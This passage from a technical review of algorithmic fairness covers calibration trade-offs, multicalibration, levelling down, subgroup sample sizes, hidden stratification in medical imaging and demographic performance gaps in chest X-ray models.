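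The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable labels had to have unequal error rates.

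Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People with the condition have the same average score in both groups.
3. People without the condition have the same average score in both groups.

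All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. To see why, let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it. Calibration means that a group's average score equals p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to

y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

If both groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). For example, if p is 20% in one group and 10% in the other, and ill people average a score of 60% in both, healthy people would average 10% in the first group and 4.4% in the second. The theorem also applies to scores from human experts. In its approximate version, the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the illness is nearly equally common in both groups.

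How large the violations must be depends on the model's accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, studied models that are calibrated over the whole population. They add up a model's miscalibration between groups and its gaps in average scores, with weights for how many people each affects, and show that the total equals

mean squared error × (a group's share of people with the condition − its share of people without it).

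In the example above, the higher-risk group makes up two-thirds of the people with the condition and just under half of those without it, so the second factor is about 0.2. Halving the squared error halves the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. More accurate foundation models may therefore ease the conflict. But violations in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so the total can be small even when two violations are large. The model also has to be calibrated overall, which TabPFN-3 was not on the loan data.

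A model can perform differently across groups even if the developer made no mistake. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that when groups differ, even the best possible model for each group generally has different sensitivities and false positive rates. For example, if more of one group's cases are mild and barely show up on a scan, any model will miss a larger share of that group's cases. Even when the figures are equal, the model may be doing worse than it could in one group. Developers need to know the cause of a gap to decide what to fix, but patients in the group with lower sensitivity face the extra risk whatever the cause and may need a different test.

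No formula can settle which criterion to give up. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, measures several criteria and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are unacceptable. This seems sensible if the hospital decides before it sees the results. Otherwise it can pick a criterion that its model already meets.

### Calibration over many groups at once

A model can be calibrated within a group and still be unfair to some of its members. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a mortgage lender that learns little about a poor community and assigns everyone there the same risk. Suppose half of the community has a 5% chance of default and half has a 35% chance. A score of 20% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but a lender that refuses anyone above 15% would refuse them all, including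 the half with a 5% risk.

Their solution is multicalibration, which requires calibration in many groups at once. The groups can overlap and might include, for instance, every combination of up to four traits. A model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted risk v,

|v − the share of people in S with predicted risk v who have the outcome| ≤ α.

The full definition makes an exception for a small share of each group. If α is 2 percentage points, then among women over 70 at a particular clinic whose stated risk is 20%, between 18% and 22% should have the outcome. The basic method is simple:

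1. Take the probabilities from any existing model.
2. Look for a group and a risk level where the predictions are wrong by more than α on average.
3. Shift those predictions by the size of the error.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Each shift makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops. The process changes only the outputs, so a hospital can apply it to a model it bought and cannot retrain, as long as the model gives probabilities and the hospital has enough patients with known outcomes. Checking many groups requires relatively little extra data, since the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Greater precision requires far more data, as halving α raises the bound about 45-fold.

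They also prove that multicalibration adds less than 6α to the squared error, so it barely reduces accuracy when α is very small. When α = 0.02, however, this bound is 0.12. If 10% of patients have a disease, predicting a 10% risk for everyone has a squared error of only 0.09, so the guarantee is uninformative in that case.

Results from practice are more reassuring. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers list the traits that matter, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the groups where predictions are off. In live tests, it beat a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. On another platform with more than 120 models, it improved a common measure of probability quality for 88.7% of them. Meta has far more data than most hospitals, though, so a small hospital should not expect the same gains.

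Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate model may have a higher false positive rate in that population, and lowering its members' predicted risks to remove the gap would not help them. Multicalibration also does not protect groups that are too small to measure or are missing from the collection of groups for which the model is calibrated. If a lender knows only which community each applicant lives in, recalibration cannot identify the reliable applicants.

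Multicalibration also cannot correct a model that predicts the wrong target. *KAISEN* describes a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients because it used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Multicalibrating its predictions would not fix this, because they would still predict cost instead of need.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds the practical requirement that the same patient should always get the same score. Otherwise, the guarantee could apply to scores drawn at random rather than to the one the doctor sees.

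### Levelling down

Suppose a cancer screen detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another. The hospital lowers the threshold for the second group until the screen detects 80% of its cases, but lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The hospital could close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for the first group until the screen detects only 80% of cases there too. The screen would then miss 100 more of every 1,000 cancers in the first group, and nobody in the second group would benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, and they object that it counts as an improvement under a criterion based only on the gap.

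Standard fairness methods usually select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality criterion. Changing the predictions a model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of those, so in practice the methods improve results for the worse-off group and worsen them for the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and loan data. With both toolkits, the better-off group's results got worse. The usual reports give only the size of the gap between groups, so a user might not notice the decline.

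*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) makes the objection more precise by comparing the goal of equal error rates with the goal of minimizing the error rate of the worst-off group. When developers pursue the second goal, no group has a higher error rate than it would under the first. They can then equalize error rates by deliberately making the model worse for the groups with lower error rates.

Some losses are justified. If a hospital has only 500 scan appointments, flagging fewer people in one group frees appointments for another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. They also suggest that a developer could deliberately worsen a model for the better-served group, as a protest, to stop a company from deploying it before it works for everyone. In medicine, refusing to release the model would be simpler and safer.

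An alternative to equalizing performance is to set a minimum standard for every group. This gives no reason to level down, because making the model worse for one group never helps it meet a minimum. But reaching the same degree of equality this way usually lowers accuracy more than leveling down does, because the model has to change predictions it is more confident about. In a cancer screen, that means more false positives in the worse-served group, and the hospital needs the staff and scanners to follow them up. A minimum sensitivity also needs a maximum false positive rate, since a model could otherwise meet the minimum by flagging everyone.

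A hospital can use the minimum to decide whether to deploy a model and still investigate gaps between groups. The minimum allows large gaps, such as 99% for one group and 86% for another, which is a fair objection if the hospital could easily raise the lower figure. This is a reason to keep measuring gaps, which Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider a useful warning sign, but it doesn't justify rejecting a model just because it has one.

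### Equal accuracy and equal outcomes

All the criteria so far depend on whether the model's predictions are correct. Disparate-impact law instead concerns outcomes, such as the share of each group that gets a loan, and can prohibit a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms one group. In July 2026, US regulators removed the disparate-impact test from their main fair-lending rule, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), but it still applies to home loans and in some states. Under a common yardstick from employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains.

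The invented lenders below each pass one test and fail the other. Each has 1,000 applicants from each group.

| | Lender 1, group X | Lender 1, group Y | Lender 2, group X | Lender 2, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Would default, and refused | 80 | 320 | 190 | 60 |
| Would repay, but refused | 90 | 60 | 110 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
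| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| Approved | 83% | 62% | 70% | 70% |

Lender 1 has equal error rates across the two groups, but group Y's approval rate is only 75% of group X's, which fails the 80% test. A perfect model would approve 90% of group X and 60% of group Y, a ratio of 67%, so it would fail by more.

Lender 2 approves the same share of each group, but its model is accurate for group X and no better than chance for group Y. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can happen when a lender has little data on a group. The errors harm both applicants in group Y who would repay and those who would default. The lender refuses 240 people in the group who would have repaid, and 20% of those it approves default, compared with 1.4% in group X.

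The best argument for comparing outcomes across groups is that the records used to measure accuracy may reflect discrimination. If employers have long paid a group less, its members may really default more often, and an accurate model will disadvantage them in lending too. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider equal selection rates appropriate when past data are likely to be prejudiced and nobody agrees on the right answers, and they give loans and hiring as examples. In medicine, equal outcomes are rarely a sensible goal. If a disease is twice as common in one group, equal rates of diagnosis would mean missing cases in that group or treating healthy people in the other.

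## How performance across groups is tested

Suppose a hospital requires a cancer-screening model to detect at least 85% of cases in every group of patients. To check this, it runs the model on patients whose diagnoses it already knows and counts the cases detected in each group. Finding enough patients is harder than counting cases, and the test can still miss a failure in a group that nobody thought to record.

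### The steps of a group test

1. List the groups, and check that the data identify their members.
2. Choose the metric, the decision threshold and the minimum standard or largest acceptable gap.
3. Work out how many patients each group needs, and collect them.
4. Run the model and calculate each group's result with a confidence interval.
5. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups.
6. Repeat the test for combinations of traits, such as older women.
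7. Report any group with too few patients as unresolved.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* suggests defining groups by medical characteristics, demographics, ethnicity and scanning equipment. The test data have to include this information, but lenders often have no record of an applicant's race.

The hospital should finish the first two steps before it sees any results. With five metrics and ten groups, it would have 50 results to choose from, and some would look good by chance. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about hospital records, and its main measure was changed after the results had been calculated. The original measure matched keywords in 362 answers and showed an improvement of 39.5 percentage points. Reviewers objected that Stinard had built both the system and the test,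 so Stinard switched to 50 questions on which two outside doctors had judged the answers. The improvement fell to 22 points. Stinard disclosed the change, which made the result less impressive, but a developer with the same freedom could switch to a measure that makes the result look better.

The choice of metric can also change how large a gap looks. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUROC was 0.89 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. On AUPRC, which summarises precision across levels of sensitivity, the scores were 0.62 and 0.45. But precision tends to fall when deaths are rarer, and the death rate was 9% among Black patients compared with 13% overall. The AUPRC gap therefore probably exaggerates the difference in how well the model ranks patients by risk. The gap still matters to doctors, because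 a larger share of the alerts for Black patients would be false.

A model can also perform worse for one group because that group has more of the difficult cases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by sampling the same mix of findings and correct answers for every demographic group, which shows whether a model does worse for some groups on comparable X-rays. A hospital should also test each group's natural mix of cases, because that determines how many errors the group will experience.

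### How many patients a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

patients with the disease. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139. Healthy patients don't count towards this number. If 2% of the group has it, the hospital needs about 6,950 members of the group. If the group makes up 5% of its patients and it tests everyone who comes in, it needs about 139,000 patients.

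Other questions take even more data. The table uses the same prevalence and group size.

| Aim | Diseased patients in the group | Members of the group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 139,000 |
| Do the same for 20 groups, with 95% confidence in all the intervals together | 330 | 16,500 | 330,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that a true sensitivity of 90% is above 85% | 360 | 18,000 | 360,000 |
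| Have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% in this group and 85% in another of the same size | 680 | 34,000 | 680,000 |

The third row is the relevant one for the hospital's minimum standard. With only 139 cases, a test would fail more than half the time to show that a model with a true sensitivity of 90% exceeds 85%, because the measured sensitivity will often be slightly too low.

Instead of testing everyone, a hospital can reduce the burden by finding 139 members of the group with confirmed cancer in its own archive and those of other hospitals. But these archives contain only cancers that somebody found, which may be the easier ones to detect. A test set of known cases also can't be used to estimate how many alerts would be false in practice.

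Real tests often have far fewer patients than they need to reliably detect gaps between groups. *KAISEN* audited clinical risk models on 78 groups. In its simulations, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates was 9% with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The median group in the audit had 308 patients, the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30, and none had as many as 8,000.

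ClinicalBench also has too few patients to compare groups reliably. It contains 400 questions about 43 patients, and the best version of the system correctly answered 71.7% of the questions about white patients and 61.8% of those about other patients. The second group had only 10 patients, and Stinard calls the comparison "severely underpowered". Even if every question were independent, the 95% interval for the 9.9-point gap would run from about −1 to 20 points. The true uncertainty is greater because many questions concern the same patient. The results are consistent with no gap and with one large enough to rule out using the system.

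Very small groups also need a different kind of confidence interval. If a model detects 9 of 10 cancers, the textbook formula gives a range of 71% to 109%, but a detection rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 60% to 98%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used simulations to test textbook intervals for a measure of how much similarly accurate models disagree about a group's patients. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% in groups of 200. The bootstrap, another common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data at random, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small groups.

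A model may serve a small group badly even if a test finds no significant gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group unresolved and reporting its size, its raw result, the interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. A hospital can then collect more data or combine similar groups. It can also look for other evidence of harm in the features the model uses and in how staff act on its output.

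The burden of proof affects how much data developers collect. If a model passes unless someone proves a gap between groups, a developer is more likely to pass by testing fewer patients. If it passes only when the lower end of the confidence interval for each group's performance is above the minimum, more data helps a good model pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes metrics based on hypothesis tests and finds that they encourage developers to gather more data. Safety-critical systems should meet the stricter rule, at least for groups large enough to make it practical.

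### Many groups and combinations of traits

If a hospital tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model works equally well in all of them, the hospital has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of cases in the table from 139 to about 330.

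The Bonferroni correction can be too cautious when groups overlap, as older patients and women do, because their results tend to be correlated. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to calculate bounds for many groups at once, which can account for the overlap. The method needs only the model's results on data its developers did not train it on, so a hospital can apply it to a model it bought.

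An audit can try to certify that a model has no unacceptable performance gap in any group, or it can flag particular groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) flags a group when there is strong evidence that its gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. Its certification is less convincing because it checks whether the confidence intervals contain a gap of zero. A small test produces wide intervals, which are more likely to contain zero, so a model could be certified because there was too little data. It would be safer to certify a model only when the intervals rule out any gap larger than the tolerance.

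Testing combinations of traits quickly increases the number of patients needed. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three types of scanner make 120 combinations. Even if all were the same size, 139 cases in each would require 16,680 patients with the disease, which at 2% prevalence means testing 834,000 patients in total. But a hospital that tests traits only one at a time can miss a serious failure. In Roller and colleagues' mortality data, the AUPRC was 0.57 for women and 0.45 for Black patients, but 0.36 for Black women.

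In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) use data from larger groups to estimate performance on small combinations of traits. They fit a regression that predicts performance from the traits, rather than scoring each combination separately. If a model does 4 points worse on older patients and 3 points worse on one scanner, a simple version would predict a 7-point drop for older patients on that scanner, even if the test included very few of them. They found this considerably more accurate than separate scores, especially for small groups. However, performance on a combination may be much worse than the regression predicts. They use statistical tests to check how well the regression fits, but those tests are also unlikely to detect a poor fit when a combination contains only a handful of people.

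### Hidden groups

All these methods require someone to have recorded the relevant trait. The classic example of a failure in an unrecorded group concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on 112,120 publicly available chest X-rays, whose labels gave the disease but did not mention drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, so the team relabelled the test images.

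Of the X-rays with a collapsed lung, 80% showed a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model was using the drain as a shortcut. A drain is a sign that doctors have already found and treated the problem, so the model worked best on patients who had the least need for detection. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, and a hospital relying on the overall AUC would not have known that the model performed worse on cases without a drain.

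Such a group can exist without a shortcut. The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for a less common type at the neck of the thigh bone. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for their sensitivity is wide, from roughly 76% to 96%, but the shortfall was still statistically significant.

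Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups:

- Experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. This worked for hip fractures, but it finds only the groups that the experts think of.
- An expert reviews the model's errors and looks for patterns, as the radiologist did with the drains. This takes less labelling but can miss rare groups.
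- An algorithm sorts the cases into clusters and compares their error rates.

They tried the third approach with a simple clustering method. On the collapsed-lung images, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely separated the groups they already knew to be important.

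### How often automated searches find real failures

Researchers have since built more capable search tools. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) converts each image into an embedding using a network trained on images and text together. It then looks for clusters of similar images on which the model being tested makes similar errors, and finds a phrase with an embedding close to that of each cluster.

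"Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings" tests a tool for finding groups on which a model fails. The test used 1,235 constructed cases in which the failing group was already labeled, drawn from everyday photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the group was rare in the training data, correlated with the correct answer, or mislabeled more often. Domino found the failing group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Newer embedding models may improve on this, but when a tool with this record finds no failing group, that is little evidence that the model is safe.

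Once a cluster is found, a person also has to work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed clusters of photos to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object-detection model failed. The researchers then checked 136 of the descriptions on a new sample of matching photos and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points lower than usual. Only 51% were correct overall, with rates of 73% for clusters from Domino, 49% for those from another tool and 35% for random collections of errors. The only statistically significant difference was between Domino and the random errors.

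A student's description wasn't much more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photos in a cluster. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time. The tools select errors, so they may show a reviewer 15 failures on X-rays with a pacemaker but leave out hundreds of similar X-rays that the model read correctly. Radiologists might do better than students on medical images, but they would face the same problem.

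Experiments on medical images offer encouraging evidence that automated searches can find hidden subgroups on which a model performs differently. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays. Testing by one known mark missed the much larger gaps that the other caused. An automated search given no information about either mark found separate clusters for every combination of the two. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier account of such an experiment, reports that one discovered group matched none of the planted ones. The researchers suggest that unknown factors in the real images may also have affected performance.

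Clustering may find planted marks more easily than natural faults. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as slight differences in how scanners produce images. If the embedding contains no trace of that variation, clustering cannot reveal it, even when it causes errors. Some clusters also make no clinical sense, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, and a doctor can't act on a warning about a group that nobody can describe.

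Any search through thousands of possible groups will find some with high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a search of language-model tests that found a combination of three properties with a 95% error rate, but treats such combinations as candidates, not confirmed findings. A hospital can split its data in two, search one half and test the candidates on the other. This halves the data for each task, which matters most for the small groups where hidden failures are likely.

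### The worst loss over every large enough group

Li and colleagues take a different approach, which avoids naming the groups at all. The hospital chooses a set of traits, Z, and a minimum group size, α, as a share of all patients. If μ(Z) is the model's expected loss for people with traits Z, the worst-case loss is

W(α) = the largest average of μ(Z) in any group that Z can define and that contains at least a share α of patients.

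This is the expected shortfall of μ, as explained earlier. The difficulty is that nobody can observe μ. The test data show whether the model missed one particular 72-year-old woman's tumour, but not how often it would miss tumours in patients like her. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W in two stages, first predicting each person's loss and then averaging over the worst share:

1. Divide the test data, which must be separate from the model's training data, into several equal parts and set one aside.
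2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z. Call its prediction m(Z), and find the cut-off that a share α of people exceed.
3. On the part set aside, calculate the expected shortfall of m(Z), which is its average over the share α of people with the highest predictions.
4. Add the average of t × (actual loss − m(Z)), where t is 1/α for people above the cut-off and 0 for everyone else.
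5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Suppose α is 5% and the part set aside contains 1,000 patients with cancer. The second model predicts an average miss rate of 30% among the 50 patients with the highest predicted risk of a miss, so step 3 gives 30%. If the screening model actually missed 18 of these 50 cancers, or 36%, step 4 adds (1/1,000) × 50 × 20 × 6% = 6 points, and the estimate becomes 36%. In this example, the estimate equals the observed miss rate among the 50 patients. The second model was trained on other patients, so its ranking could not depend on whether the screening model missed these patients' cancers.

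The correction in step 4, which the 2021 version of the method lacked, guarantees that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of patients n grows, as it would for a simple average. This holds even if the second model's error shrinks more slowly, provided it shrinks somewhat faster than n^(−1/3). In large samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors then contains the true W about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove error bounds for limited samples. These bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the minimum group size doubles them.

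In practice, the main weakness is the second model. If it cannot identify which patients are at risk, it may predict nearly the same loss for everyone, and the estimate will be close to the overall average. A reassuring result is therefore useful only if the second model predicts errors reasonably well.

The result also depends on what Z includes. If Z includes only age, the method considers only groups defined by age. Adding more traits lets it consider more groups and makes the standard stricter. If Z includes the input and the correct answer, the worst group may consist of little more than the model's errors. A hospital that included age, sex, scanner and other illnesses would still miss the chest-drain problem unless Z also included the drain or something closely related to it, such as an embedding of the image.

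Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict warfarin doses, using data on 4,788 patients. They included every available trait in Z, from genes to other medicines, because a wrong dose can harm any patient. Linear regression did about as well as three alternatives, two of them much more flexible, even for the 5% of patients for whom the models performed worst. Since it is also easier to understand, this is a good reason to prefer it. But for all four models, the loss in that 5%, about 240 people, was up to six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 times as large on that scale. The comparison can help a hospital choose among the models, but it doesn't show that any of them is good enough.

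A second study, on satellite images, suggests that the method can help predict how well models will perform on new data. The researchers compared three conventional networks with one built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. On images from before 2014, all four classified buildings and land use with about 60% accuracy. One of the conventional networks had the lowest average loss, but the CLIP-based model had a much lower worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the network that had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. All the models did worst on images from Africa, where the figures were 38% and 31%. The study used only one dataset, and 38% accuracy is still poor.

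### When the test uses the wrong answers

A test can have plenty of patients in every group and still mislead if it checks the model against the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied the algorithm from the previous section, which used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. US health systems used its scores to choose patients for extra care. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so a calibration test against cost would have found little wrong.

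Spending and illness differed as targets because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the problem by comparing the scores with direct measures of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Any hospital can make the same kind of check before it tests a model.

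Even when a test has the right target, its recorded answers may be wrong. In an audit of 120 ClinicalBench questions, Stinard found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. For example, the software that wrote the answers treated "history of heart failure" as a past illness, but doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition. Roller and colleagues found that about 30% of the urgency labels in their emergency-department data were wrong.

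Wrong labels especially distort a comparison between groups when they are more common in one group. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both of two groups. If the first group's labels are correct but 20% of the people labelled as ill in the second group are healthy, the model's measured sensitivity in the second group will be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The hospital would measure a 16-point gap even though the model performs equally well in both groups. Testing more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error, so it is worth having doctors check a sample of labels from each group first.

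### What developers of biomedical models have tested

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined what the developers of more than 50 biomedical foundation models reported about robustness, meaning how consistently a model performs when the data change. Some developers reported several kinds of test.

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
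|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on deliberately shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, and a hospital that adapts one of these models can run its own. Still, the most common kind of evidence, similar scores on several datasets, is weak. Xian and colleagues note that we usually don't know how the datasets are related, so similar scores do not guarantee robustness. A model that detects collapsed lungs could do well on five datasets by detecting chest drains instead, if most of the patients with collapsed lungs in each dataset already had one.

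One proposal is for developers to write a specification for each use, listing the conditions under which the model must keep working, and to test each one. For a system that drafts reports on MRI scans, the example specification includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common imaging faults and cropped images. It also allows the system to refuse a scan whose quality is too low. A hospital could add the patient groups it serves to the list, with a minimum result for each.

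## What studies of medical models have found

Much of the evidence on gaps between patient groups comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large collections that include each patient's age and sex. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models trained on such collections missed disease more often in under-served groups, including Black patients. Developers tried to remove these gaps through training, but in 2024 Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that corrections that worked at one hospital often did not work at new ones. Both teams studied conventional networks, which learn from disease labels.

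### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Foundation models might do better, because they can learn from X-rays and reports without disease labels and so are less exposed to the labellers' biases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on CheXzero. Its developers built it by further training CLIP, a general model of images and text, on X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. To look for pneumonia, CheXzero compares an X-ray's embedding with those of the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

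The researchers used about 859,000 X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam to compare how often the model CheXzero missed disease in each demographic group. For 666 X-rays from Stanford, they also compared it with three radiologists who had read the same images. CheXzero did as well as the radiologists or better on three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, where its AUC was 0.94. But its miss rates varied more than the radiologists' did between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women.

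This sample is too small to measure the racial gaps well. About 5% of the full Stanford collection comes from Black patients. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 36 X-rays of Black patients, including 15 of Black women, and only some of those show any given disease. The paper reports a P value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for one comparison, but this appears to overstate the evidence because the calculation seems to treat 1,000 random resamples of the same 666 X-rays as independent data. If so, more resampling would shrink the P value further even with no new patients.

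The Boston collection is far larger, with 357,167 X-rays, although software extracted its labels from the reports. The team measured how often the model classified ill patients in this collection as healthy. This error was more common for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and more common still for Black women. Among women, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80.

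The team used 39,053 X-rays labelled by doctors in Spain to examine 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The paper gives a range of 22.5 to 26.0 points for this gap, but only 102 X-rays showed multiple nodules. If half of them came from women, the usual 95% range would extend at least 10 points in each direction. The consistent pattern across dozens of findings is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

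On the Boston test data, CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps than a conventional network of similar accuracy. On the other four collections, the conventional network generally had the smaller gaps, so CheXzero's advantage did not carry over to new hospitals.

The team found similar gaps in a second vision-language model, KAD. Both models are several years old, and the researchers shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which can hide small signs of disease. Newer models that use higher-resolution images could have different gaps.

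### Studies with smaller gaps between patients

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested two newer encoders, MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO. They trained both further on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, then froze the encoders and fitted small classifiers for 20 labels, such as rib fracture. They compared performance across groups using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

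| Comparison | Group with lower score | Gap | That group's share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner maker | Fujifilm, against Carestream | 6% | 38% |
| Care setting | Outpatients | 5% | 40% |
| Age | 20 to 40 | 5% | 16% |
| Ethnicity | Non-White | 3% | 13% |
| Sex | Men | 2% | 49% |

The gap between scanner makers was twice the gap between ethnic groups. Ilse and colleagues suspect a labelling error. Some original Fujifilm images were tagged as processed copies, so the software that selected one image per visit may have picked a worse one. If they are right, better file handling would help patients with Fujifilm images more than any change to the model, and an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the problem.

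The metric may explain part of the other gaps, because AUPRC tends to fall when a finding is rarer. Young people and outpatients probably have fewer findings than elderly inpatients, which would lower the model's AUPRC for them even if it ranked their cases equally well.

The study had hundreds of thousands of test images, enough to detect small differences in average scores. However, it put all non-White patients into one group, so the average could hide a serious failure for Black patients. Black patients contributed 3% of the images, which would be roughly 10,000 in the test set, enough to report their results separately. The study also doesn't report miss rates at a decision threshold or results for combined groups such as young Black women. Its 3% gap is therefore compatible with the larger gaps that Yang and colleagues found.

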